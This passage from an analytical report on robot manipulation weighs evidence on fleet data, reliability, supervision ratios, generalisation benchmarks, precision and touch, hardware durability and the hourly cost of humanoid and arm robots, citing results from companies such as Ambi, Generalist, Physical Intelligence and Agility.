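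The clearest evidence from picking comes from Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics. It first trained its parcel-sorting arms in simulation, which made them good enough to sell. By January 2025 it had deployed over 80 machines and recorded more than 200,000 hours of work, or about 2,500 hours per machine. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes how the company used the recordings to pretrain a model to predict one camera's view from another's, then trained it further for two jobs.

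The new model's error in judging depth from a pair of images was 19% lower than that of Ambi's previous best model, which had been in production for more than six months. Its error in predicting whether a suction grip would hold was 16% lower. Both figures measure prediction error, not the number of parcels dropped. The old and new models also differed in design, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the data.

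Another comparison better isolates the effect of the training data. The depth model's error was 23% higher when the team pretrained it on public image collections instead of Ambi's own. The collections may have differed in size as well as subject, but the result suggests that a company's own recordings are worth having. Satish and colleagues found no clear levelling-off as the data grew, and cost and computing power limited them to about a tenth of the data they had.

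A fleet of 80 machines recorded more data than its owner could afford to train on, and training on part of it made the machines usefully better at a job they already did. Ambi also plans to build its parcel-stacking robot on the same model. That would be a modest form of the broader flywheel, in which one product's data helps launch another, though stacking parcels is similar to sorting them.

### Will manipulation move faster than driving?

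Patel asked Levine why household robots wouldn't follow the path of driverless cars, with an impressive demonstration in five years but nothing anyone could buy for another ten. Levine gave several reasons but conceded that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem".

Levine began with perception. In 2009, engineers could build a vision system that worked well in a demonstration but failed elsewhere. Learned systems now cope far better with unfamiliar places. Levine argued only that this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, not that robots are easier than cars. The argument is strong but limited. Ambi was still cutting its depth errors by a fifth after years of collecting parcel images from its own cameras, and better vision doesn't supply the missing data on force and touch.

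Levine also expects common sense to help. A robot can use a language model to get a sensible guess about what might happen if it walks past a slippery-floor sign, without having to learn from a fall. No driverless car could do that in 2009. Such guesses should prevent many foolish decisions, especially in homes, where odd situations are common. They help less with physical execution, since a robot that has the information that a jar lid turns anticlockwise may still be unable to open the jar.

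His most persuasive reason is that many mistakes in manipulation do little harm. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised, though they wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone. A robot can therefore learn by retrying, as with the badly folded shirt. People can also help without touching the controls. While working on its π0.5 model, Physical Intelligence found that once the robot was fairly competent, it improved when somebody told it the next step, such as putting the cup in the sink.

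Reliability is easier to prove when mistakes do little harm, because the robot can be held to a lower standard. By the same rule of thumb as for road deaths, a company could show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts by running 3,000 without a failure. At 200 attempts per shift, one robot would finish in 15 shifts. For many factory jobs, this removes the step that took driverless cars years. More varied work needs more testing. A household robot with 300 chores would need 900,000 flawless attempts to meet the same standard on each, and moving it to a different home could require more. Levine agreed that some manipulation is safety-critical. A robot carrying hot oil past a toddler, for example, could cause serious injury, as a car can.

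The last reason is that a robot can start with a narrow job, such as making coffee, and take on more as it improves. Ambi started this way and had paying customers with only dozens of machines. But Waymo also started narrowly, in one suburban area, and took six years to expand from there to 14 cities. Throughout, it did one task, with much the same body, on roads built to common rules. A robot that moves from making coffee to doing laundry has to handle different objects, make different movements and meet a different standard of success. If practice at one job helps little with the next, adding a job will be more like developing a new product than like expanding Waymo to a new city.

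Driving also had a source of data that manipulation lacks. People buy cars to get around and would drive them anyway, so Tesla's customers pay for the hardware, do the driving and correct the software. People don't buy robot arms to steer them by hand all day, so robot companies have to either build a machine worth buying before its owners will give them any data, or pay for the recordings themselves. Robot fleets are still small. Telexistence, whose work AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* describes, has deployed just over 300 robots with Japanese convenience-store chains, about as many as Waymo has taxis in Austin.

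## What robots can and cannot yet do with their hands

How far robot fleets grow beyond a few hundred machines depends largely on how well robots handle objects. That takes several skills, which improve at different speeds. In 2026, robots became reliable and fairly fast at selected jobs in fixed set-ups. They remained much weaker at fitting parts together precisely, coping with new situations and finishing long tasks, although scores on several benchmarks rose steeply after August.

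### Reliability and speed

The most detailed results on reliability come from GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. It averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0, its predecessor, averaged 64% on the same three jobs, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data, so it had to adapt to both the robot's body and the job from about an hour of recordings.

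Generalist also filmed GEN-1 on long runs without human intervention. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts and more than 200 boxes. By the rule of thumb used for road deaths (three divided by the number of trials), the block-packing run suggests a failure rate below about 0.17%, and the T-shirt run suggests one below 3.5%. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would have a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts in a row, so the T-shirt run is weak evidence of reliability above 99%. If Generalist picked its best runs to show, even these limits are too optimistic. The company also says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

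GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. The timing starts when the robot touches the box to fold it and stops when the fold is complete, so it excludes fetching the cardboard and putting the box aside. GEN-1 also put a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds.

Making a robot faster takes more than speeding up its motors, because at higher speeds objects slide and swing more, camera images blur, and the policy has less time to react. Generalist says its robots can become faster than the people who demonstrated the task, partly because the robots learn from their own attempts. It also credits its pretraining data, which comes from people wearing light recording devices, because they move more naturally than people steering a robot.

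In a speech reported by 董, AgiBot's Yao Maoqing claimed a much higher success rate, 99.99%, for one job on an electronics production line. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 100 hours of continuous work at GEN-1's box-folding pace, which a busy production line can supply. In the same speech, Yao estimated that his version of the "ChatGPT moment", with 70 to 80% success on everyday tasks, would take around 100 million hours of data. That is 100 times the size of the largest collections in late 2026.

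### How many robots one person can supervise

At 12.1 seconds per box, 100 boxes take about 20 minutes. A robot with 99% success therefore fails about once every 20 minutes of continuous folding. The number of robots that one person can look after is roughly

N = uT / (qr)

where T is the time per attempt, q is the share of attempts that fail, r is the time a person needs to fix a failure, and u is the share of the person's time available for fixes. The table assumes that u is one half. Failures arrive at random, so a person who was busy all the time would leave many robots waiting.

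| Success rate | Folding time between failures | Failures per robot in 8 hours | Robots per person with 2-minute fixes | Robots per person with 10-minute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 minutes | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 3.4 hours | 2.4 | 50 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 34 hours | 0.24 | 500 | 100 |

If a supervisor paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to fix each failure, supervision adds $6 to the cost of each robot-hour at 99% success, 60 cents at 99.9% and 6 cents at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only 54 cents per robot-hour, so customers would pay for reliability beyond 99.9% mainly to avoid damaged goods and stopped production lines.

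A slow job needs less supervision than a fast one with the same success rate. If each attempt takes three minutes instead of 12 seconds, one person could look after about 75 robots that succeed 99% of the time. Success rates per attempt can therefore mislead a buyer, who needs to know how many failures occur per hour and how long each takes to fix.

The calculation also assumes that the robot stops and signals when something goes wrong. If it passes on badly folded boxes instead, someone has to inspect every box, and a better policy saves hardly any labour until it is reliable enough to run without inspection. For many jobs, a sensor that detects bad results may be as useful as another tenfold cut in the failure rate.

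### New robots and new tasks

A robot's high reliability at one workbench is weak evidence of how it will perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, also released in April 2026, is a better test of new situations because one general model does every task without extra training for each. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion parameters that takes an unusually detailed prompt. During training, the prompt can include the attempt's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. In use, the model receives a prompt for fast, top-quality movement without mistakes.

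As in RECAP, the labels let the developers train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to copy them. The training data included attempts that robots had made while practising with RECAP. The general model matched the success of separate models specialised for espresso, laundry and box building, and worked faster on the hardest laundry and on boxes. A version trained without the robots' own test attempts did worse. This is good evidence that a general model can learn what specialised robots have learned, which a data flywheel requires. But the model improved at jobs the robots had practised, so the result doesn't show that their experience helps with other jobs.

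π0.7 also transferred a skill to a different body. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms and had no laundry recordings at all from its pair of larger UR5e industrial arms. On the large arms, π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The operators would presumably improve with practice, so the comparison covers only first attempts. The model didn't simply replay the old movements, either. People steering the small arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms.

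If this kind of transfer works widely, developers could record demonstrations on cheap arms and use them on expensive ones, and robot makers with different machines could use the same data.

Physical Intelligence's main example of a new task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task when given only the overall instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used the recorded instructions to train a model that generates them automatically, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to steer the robot through the task, so spoken coaching could be a way to collect training data from working robots with little effort.

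### Recombination or recall?

Critics doubt that the air-fryer task was new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of its own robots closing an air fryer and some footage of another arm in the public DROID dataset. It described these as "quite different" from the test. But according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the arm in the DROID footage opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, an action very close to putting in a sweet potato.

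Ai and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of this kind of generalisation and that the practical benefit is the same either way. That is true for a customer who wants an air fryer loaded, but the difference matters for a forecast. If the model needs a close match in its training data, its range of jobs can grow only as fast as the data's coverage. If it can recombine skills, the range could grow much faster, because 100 skills make 4,950 possible pairs.

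Removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and repeating the task would directly test whether the model was recalling those recordings or recombining other skills. Ai and colleagues ran a broader test, in which removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on short, unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This is evidence that variety matters, but it doesn't separate recall from recombination, because variety would help both. The shirt result is stronger evidence of generalisation, because the company can check whether it ever recorded laundry on the large arms. Overall, π0.7 often exceeded 90% success on familiar tasks and reached 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

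Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can take instructions from a demonstrated movement instead of words. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, explains that a person shows the robot a task once with handheld grippers, for 3 to 12 seconds. The robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions, without retraining. In one example, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. Given a dustpan instead, it used its other hand to push the blocks on and tipped them into the bowl. A few seconds can't teach a robot how to grasp or push, so the demonstration must work by selecting skills the model already has. Generalist likewise compares it to reminding the model of something it can almost do.

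### Tests in homes and laboratories

Figure, an American maker of humanoids, tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The recordings produced a large gain, but Figure ran the tests itself.

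*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent benchmark, though it covers laboratory tasks and not homes. Universities built it, and no company takes part in the official evaluation. It includes 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real two-armed robots. The researchers trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task. For the real tasks, three evaluators scored videos of the trials double-blind.

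By 3 July 2026, the best of 30 models completed 8.8% of the simulated tasks, compared with 76% for people steering the simulated robot. On real robots, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had the highest success rate of ten models, at 12.8%, while people steering the same robots succeeded every time. π0.5 stacked bowls in 6 of 10 attempts but never hung up mugs or put the cap on a pen.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* then set a new record in the simulated part. The table compares its success rate on each skill with that of the best of the 30 earlier models, which varies by skill.

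| Skill tested in simulation | Best of 30 models | Xiaomi | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 9.3% | 17.0% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 14.9% | 23.7% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | 1.7% | 3.6% | 79.8% |
| Average | 8.8% | 13.9% | 76.0% |

The 13.9% average is far below the 75% that *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports for four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, mainly because the training data covered the tasks less well. Xiaomi had recorded those four tasks on its own robots, so only the rooms and objects were new. RoboDojo used an unfamiliar robot, a wide range of deliberately hard tasks and few demonstrations. A robot can therefore have a high success rate in new places and still fail at most jobs its training data did not cover.

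Small changes to a scene also lowered scores sharply. The best of the 30 models scored 22 out of 100 in the standard scenes, but only 1.6 when Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter. The demonstrations for these tasks had shown only the standard scenes, so the drop is partly due to narrow training data.

These July scores were soon out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. Playground credits the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Large language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically to control robots.

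Playground's main measure is the odds of beating π0, which reached 104 to 1 for the top policy. These odds measure relative skill, and π0 completed only 1.7% of RoboDojo's real tasks, so a policy could beat it almost every time and still fail at most of them. Playground finds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. It projects that if the pace of progress since September continues, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year.

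Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the jump is large enough to take seriously. Cost could limit its effect on deployment at first. The projected price is about $12 per task, with each task taking minutes. At five minutes per task, that would be $144 an hour, well above the wages for most manual work.

### Why tight fits need so much data

*The Curse of Precision* gives a formula for how quickly the demand for data rises as a task becomes more exact. Its simulated robot arm learned by imitation to push a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. The researchers also tested block stacking and ball rolling. For a fixed success rate, they found that

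log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the tolerance, so a smaller P means a harder task. The constants m and n come from fitting the curve. The constant c is the tightest tolerance that the whole system can approach, however much data it gets. For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm.

As the clearance shrinks, the fraction 1/(P − c) grows slowly at first and then very fast. It is 0.13 at 10 mm, 0.38 at 5 mm and would be 1.54 at 3 mm. Because the fraction determines the logarithm of N, the number of demonstrations, each increase in the fraction multiplies N.

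The same experiments show how much data improves reliability at each clearance. If S is the success rate, then

log(1 − S) = a log N + b

The slope a shows how fast failures fall as data grows. Cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(−1/a) times as many demonstrations.

| Clearance | Slope a | Data needed for a tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 25 times as much |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times |
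| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times |

The larger multiples are extrapolations far beyond the simulated experiments, and each point on the curves comes from a single training run. The multiple for 4 mm is especially sensitive to the slope, and would be 10,000 if the slope were −0.25 instead of −0.19. The general pattern, that collecting more of the same demonstrations soon becomes impractical for tight fits, is more reliable than any particular figure.

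Better equipment and better demonstrations work much faster. Removing the wrist camera worsened the limit c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, while changing the scripted demonstrator's behavior improved it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator made two small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The new one pushed straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. These made better training data because the original demonstrator's corrections had left no clear link between what the camera saw and the right next movement.

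Real robots can already manage fits tighter than 2.35 mm. AgiBot's phone-charging robots reached 97.5% on a task that involves getting a plug into a socket. They didn't learn by imitation alone, so the formula doesn't apply to them. But general models don't automatically have this precision. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, each of the ten models failed all ten of its attempts to insert a charger.

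Precision may now be improving quickly too. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading policy's odds of success in three months. Factories can also make these tasks easier by adding a funnel or guide. Widening a tolerance from 4 mm to 10 mm this way could reduce the data needed by more than any collection programme could supply.

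### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that most developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. He thinks video of people's hands leaves out what makes hands skilful, so collecting more of it won't help.

His argument starts with the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image recognition and language. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that preserves what matters to people, although the systems seem to learn everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Image models keep neighbouring pixels together. Language models start from writing, which people invented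 to carry language across time and distance. No comparable technology exists for capturing, storing and replaying touch.

Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

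Later results have weakened part of this argument. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions from the robot, yet the robots it controls fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso. Brooks had pointed to a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, including one with an inside-out shirt sleeve. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on similar tasks, such as turning a shirt inside out, and it performed nearly as well as models specialised for them.

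Robots like these still have some sense of force. If the controller commands the gripper to close fully and it stops halfway, the gap between the commanded and actual positions gives a rough idea of how hard it is squeezing. Wrist cameras also show cloth bunching up or a box flap bending. These signals are crude, but a robot can practise with them thousands of times, while the woman with numb fingers had no such practice. She also lit the match in the end, so losing fingertip touch slowed her down but didn't make the task impossible. Brooks could reply that she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, which is far more than most robots have.

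RoboDojo's human operators inserted the charger every time, even though remote control gives them little or no sense of touch. The arms, grippers and cameras were therefore good enough for that task, and the policies lacked skill. But this evidence is biased against Brooks, because developers choose benchmark tasks that people can demonstrate by remote control, and those rarely require touch. Finding a coin at the bottom of a bag or noticing that a screw has started to cross-thread would test his claim more fairly.

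Touch could also matter more when people record demonstrations than when the robot works. People wearing Generalist's devices handle real objects, so their own sense of touch shapes the movements that the robot later copies. Brooks himself praised an MIT device that lets wearers move a robot hand fitted with touch sensors using their own hand and feel the forces on the robot hand's joints. That approach would give developers both natural movements and a record of touch.

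The remaining disagreement is about which jobs need touch. A useful experiment would be to train the same policy with and without fingertip sensors, then compare the two on objects hidden from the cameras and on parts that break before they visibly bend. Brooks's argument is a serious objection to forecasts that robots will be able to do any manual job by 2030, but a much weaker one to forecasts of large fleets that fold, pack and sort by then.

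### Long tasks

Even rare errors add up over a long task. If failures are independent and the robot cannot recover from them, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

A simulated kitchen benchmark called RoboCasa365 shows this drop. Xiaomi's model completed 80% of the single-skill tasks, 57% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 32% of the multi-step tasks that were new to it. The previous best on the new tasks was 15%. Xiaomi has also shown its model packing a suitcase across a whole room on a real robot, which took more than ten minutes.

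Recovering from mistakes can matter more than making fewer of them. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If the robot notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 98%. GEN-1 recovers from mistakes when it sorts car parts into kits, which it did for more than an hour without help. If a washer slips in the gripper, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it against the edge of a slot to straighten it, or use its other hand. Generalist warns that such improvisation can also be a liability. For example, shaking a bag to settle its contents works well for clothes, but a customer would not want the robot to do it with glasses.

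Recovery doesn't help if the robot loses track of what it has already done. In one RoboDojo task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. The best of 30 models on such memory tasks had memory built in and succeeded 12% of the time. None of the others reached 5%. π0.7 receives up to six past images from each camera, taken one second apart, and a separate planning model can use the history of earlier instructions. That may be enough for a five-minute recipe, but a robot doing a week's housework also needs to remember which sheets it has washed and where it put them.

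A robot doing 30 chores a day would do about 5,400 in the six months of unaided housework that Levine had in mind. With a 99% success rate, it would fail at about 54 of them, or one every three or four days, which many households might accept if the failures were harmless. With the 56% success rate that Figure measured in unfamiliar homes, it would fail at about 13 chores a day.

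## Hardware: hands, durability, supply and the cost of a working hour

A robot that does a job well for an hour still has to do it for thousands of hours before it pays for itself. Its hands, joints and battery have to last that long, and companies have to build it in quantity at a price that competes with wages. Most published figures on how long robots last come from their manufacturers.

### Parts that wear out

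Hands are the weakest part. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy study based partly on industry interviews, estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. A human-sized finger has little room for a motor, so many designs keep the motors in the palm or forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, thin cables that run over small pulleys. The cables stretch and fray. A hand that grasps something every 12 seconds for 16 hours a day closes about 1.75 million times a year.

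Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its humanoid model ran for more than 1,250 hours over six months in a factory, and that the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. The forearm has to fit three axes of movement into a small space that is hard to cool. Figure calls the failures "minimal" but gives no number, and Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not share data on how well the robots met their targets. At 120 hours a week, a robot would reach 1,250 hours in about ten weeks, so the trial provides little evidence of how a robot would hold up over an intended life of five years.

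The rest of the body contains 25 to 35 actuators, each combining a motor with a mechanism that reduces the motor's speed to increase its force. Harmonic gearboxes do this with a thin toothed ring that flexes as it turns. They move very precisely, but the flexing can fatigue the ring. Some limbs instead use roller screws, in which threaded rollers between a screw and a nut turn rotation into a strong push. The rollers need very precise grinding. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that precision parts have not had the price cuts that competition brought to hands. According to Roland Berger, nobody has yet shown how long the bearings last under continuous walking.

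Heat limits how hard a robot can work all day. A motor draws current even when it is only holding a heavy box still. Its force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat rises with the square of the current, so holding twice the weight produces four times the heat. A robot that lifts a load easily in a demonstration may therefore overheat if it does so all afternoon.

Roland Berger puts battery life at two to eight hours per charge, with an industry target of 16 hours by 2028, while Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) gives 90 minutes to five hours. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, aims to get 20 hours of work a day from its Digit v5 by charging it quickly (eWeek, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). That schedule allows at most one hour of charging for every five hours of work, so a five-hour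 battery would have to recharge in an hour and a 90-minute battery in 18 minutes. Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens a battery's life. At four charges a day, the five-hour battery would also go through about 1,460 charges a year. Lithium-ion cells typically last for one to three thousand, so the owner can expect to replace the battery every year or two.

Onboard computers are less of a problem, though they compete with the motors for power and cooling. AgiBot's phone-packing robots avoided this by running the policy on a server, but lost network connections then caused some of their faults. Touch sensors are much less mature. Roland Berger estimates that human-level touch would take more than 100 sensors per hand. Even that would probably be coarse, since Brooks puts the number of receptors in each human fingertip at about 1,000. Every extra sensor also needs wiring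 that survives constant bending.

Some of these problems are specific to humanoids. An arm bolted to a bench can plug into the wall, has no legs to wear out and can often use a simple two-fingered gripper. Levine told Patel that the number of fingers robots need is still an open question. He also said that 2025's AI did not use everything the hardware could do, and that he worried more about reliability and cost. People buy more robots when they are cheaper, and more robots collect more data.

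### Falling prices

Robot prices have fallen quickly, but the figures describe very different machines.

| Machine | Price | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 research robot | $400,000 | 2014 | Purchase price of a robot Levine used |
| Research arm | $30,000 | About 2016 | Levine's purchase for his Berkeley laboratory |
| Arm at Physical Intelligence | About $3,000 | 2025 | Levine's estimate |
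| EngineAI humanoid | Under 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) | August 2026 | Maker's claim about cost |
| Industrial humanoid | $14,000–18,000 | 2026 | Deloitte's estimated average |
| Agility's Digit v5 | About $200,000 | September 2026 | Maker's illustrative price |
| Advanced humanoid | $20,000–30,000 | 2035 | Roland Berger's projection |

The PR2 was a complete robot with two arms and a wheeled base, so comparing it with a single $3,000 arm exaggerates the fall in price. Comparing two single arms instead gives a tenfold drop in about nine years, or 23% a year. Deloitte estimates that conventional industrial robots get only about 3% cheaper each year.

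The EngineAI figure is from TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), and the Digit price is from Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). Production volume and profit each explain part of the price gap. But Agility also plans for Digit to last five years while working long days, and a cheap humanoid that wears out in one year could cost more per hour than a buyer would expect from its price.

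Roland Berger projects that the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, assuming mass production and big reductions in actuator costs. Body actuators account for $4,000 and hands for $1,400, together nearly half the total. The frame, computers, sensors, battery, wiring and other parts make up the rest. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the company's stock-market filing, Sankar (2026) puts the parts for one Digit robot at about $150,000 at launch.

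Agility expects that figure to fall to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two volumes, the cost would have to fall by about 24% with each doubling of annual output. Solar panel costs fell by roughly a fifth with each doubling of cumulative output, so the target is ambitious but not absurd. Reaching the volume is harder. Agility's schedule puts only about 7,000 robots in operation in 2030, so it probably won't reach the $30,000 level by then.

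### Why better software can use cheaper machines

A conventional factory robot replays a stored path, often without sensing where the part is. If slack in its gears lets the gripper shift by 5 mm, the robot can miss by 5 mm every time, so its maker has to pay for stiff arms and precise gears.

A learned policy can use camera images to correct errors in the arm's position. If the wrist camera shows that the gripper is 5 mm too far left, and each correction halves the remaining error, the error is about 0.6 mm after three corrections. Levine told Patel that this kind of visual feedback is one reason arms have become cheaper, along with larger production runs and better engineering.

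This works only for errors that the camera can see and the robot has time to correct. It helps little when a hand blocks the view or a part breaks on first contact, and software can't repair a snapped tendon. Better policies therefore reduce the need for precision much more than the need for durability, so a cheap arm that is accurate enough may still fail too often for a factory.

### The cost of a useful hour

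The price of a robot means little until the buyer knows how many hours it will work, how much help it needs and how fast it is. The cost of getting one hour's worth of human work from it is

C = (P/H + U + S) / v

P is the purchase price including installation, H is the hours the robot works over its lifetime, U is upkeep per hour, S is supervision per hour, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person. A robot at half human speed has v = 0.5, which doubles all the other costs for the same amount of work.

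By Agility's figures, a customer pays about $200,000 for a Digit, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. In the company's model, the robot works 120 hours a week for five years, or about 31,000 hours. Purchase and installation then cost $7.05 per working hour, and software and maintenance cost $5.77. If the robot works only 40 hours a week over the same five years, those costs rise to $21.15 and $17.31. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical $20,000 robot that lasts 6,000 hours and needs $2 of upkeep an hour. Supervisors cost $30 an hour in every case.

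| Speed and supervision | Digit, 40 hours a week | Digit, 120 hours a week | Invented cheap robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed, 2 robots per supervisor | $107 | $56 | $41 |
| Half speed, 20 robots per supervisor | $80 | $29 | $14 |
| Full speed, 2 robots per supervisor | $53 | $28 | $20 |
| Full speed, 20 robots per supervisor | $40 | $14 | $7 |

Agility compares its robot, Digit, with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. On one shift, Digit always costs more than that worker, because the machine alone costs $38 an hour. On the long schedule, the largest cost depends on how many robots each supervisor oversees. With two, supervision costs $15 an hour per robot, more than purchase and upkeep together. With 20, it costs $1.50, and purchase becomes the largest cost.

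Supervision makes up an even larger share of the cheap robot's cost. Halving the robot's price would save $1.67 an hour, while going from 2 to 20 robots per supervisor would save $13.50. If the robots work at half human speed with two per supervisor, supervision alone costs $30 per hour's worth of human work. Even a free robot would then save almost nothing compared with human labor, so at that stage a developer gains more from better software than from cheaper parts.

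This result changes where wages are low. If workers and supervisors both cost $7 an hour, one supervisor for two cheap robots adds $3.50 per robot-hour, less than the $5.33 for the machine. Even at full speed, the robot would cost about $8.80 an hour, more than the worker. To compete with workers in low-wage countries, robots therefore need cheaper hardware as well as better software.

### Why published estimates differ so much

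Minevich (2026) explains in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that Roland Berger's widely quoted figure of $2 an hour covers energy, software, network costs and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12 an hour, and reports from early industrial deployments put the cost above $35.

The $2 hourly figure leaves out the robot's purchase price, which would add only about 80 cents an hour over 31,000 hours if the robot costs $25,000, as Roland Berger projects for 2035. Leaving out supervision and speed matters more. The figure also assumes prices that Roland Berger expects only in 2035, so a buyer can't use it to judge a robot in 2026.

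Hours of use explain much of the rest. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, uses Agility's rental price of $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. A rented Digit then costs about $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and $51 if it works 40 hours a week. It costs less than a worker at $30.50 an hour only if it works more than 68 hours a week. Sankar assumes cheaper workers, at $24 to $28 an hour, and calculates that the robot breaks even at 300 to 350 hours a month. Both calculations leave out the cost of supervision and assume that the robot works as fast as a person.

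That last assumption is doubtful. JPMorgan estimates that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which means each works at about half a person's speed. Rojas notes that Agility has not published how many totes (plastic storage boxes) Digit moves in an hour. TMTPost's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) estimates output from Digit's work for the logistics company GXO in Georgia. The site took about 17 months to reach 100,000 totes, or 196 a day, roughly what one person could move in a shift. TMTPost calculates that a robot's work would cost 2.3 times as much as human labour if the robot did a fifth as much per hour as a person.

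The daily average doesn't show how fast Digit works, because it includes days when the robots may not have worked and hours when there may have been no totes to move. But the customer pays for any idle time too. If a robot is idle half the time, its purchase cost per hour of work doubles, just as it would if the robot lasted half as long.

A robot's speed can improve after installation. Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) describes a logistics robot from the Chinese company Robotera that went from about 100 to 1,200 items an hour in six months, matching a skilled worker's pace. The published figures leave out the engineers' time during those months. Huxiu found no project that had disclosed its robot's price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings together.

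The same article examines Agility's claim that a customer recovers the upfront cost in 1.1 years. That figure counts only the robot's $200,000 price. With installation and annual fees included, payback takes about 1.4 years if the robot works 120 hours a week, before any wage increases. At 40 hours a week, or one shift, it takes eight years, which is longer than the robot's assumed life.

A Digit may not last even five years. Sankar notes that Agility wrote off $2.8 million of assets in 2025 and ended the year with $15.9 million of property and equipment, mostly deployed robots. Sankar suspects the written-off assets were older robots retired early, though the filing does not identify them. If a Digit lasts three years instead of five, its purchase cost on the long schedule rises by $4.70 an hour.

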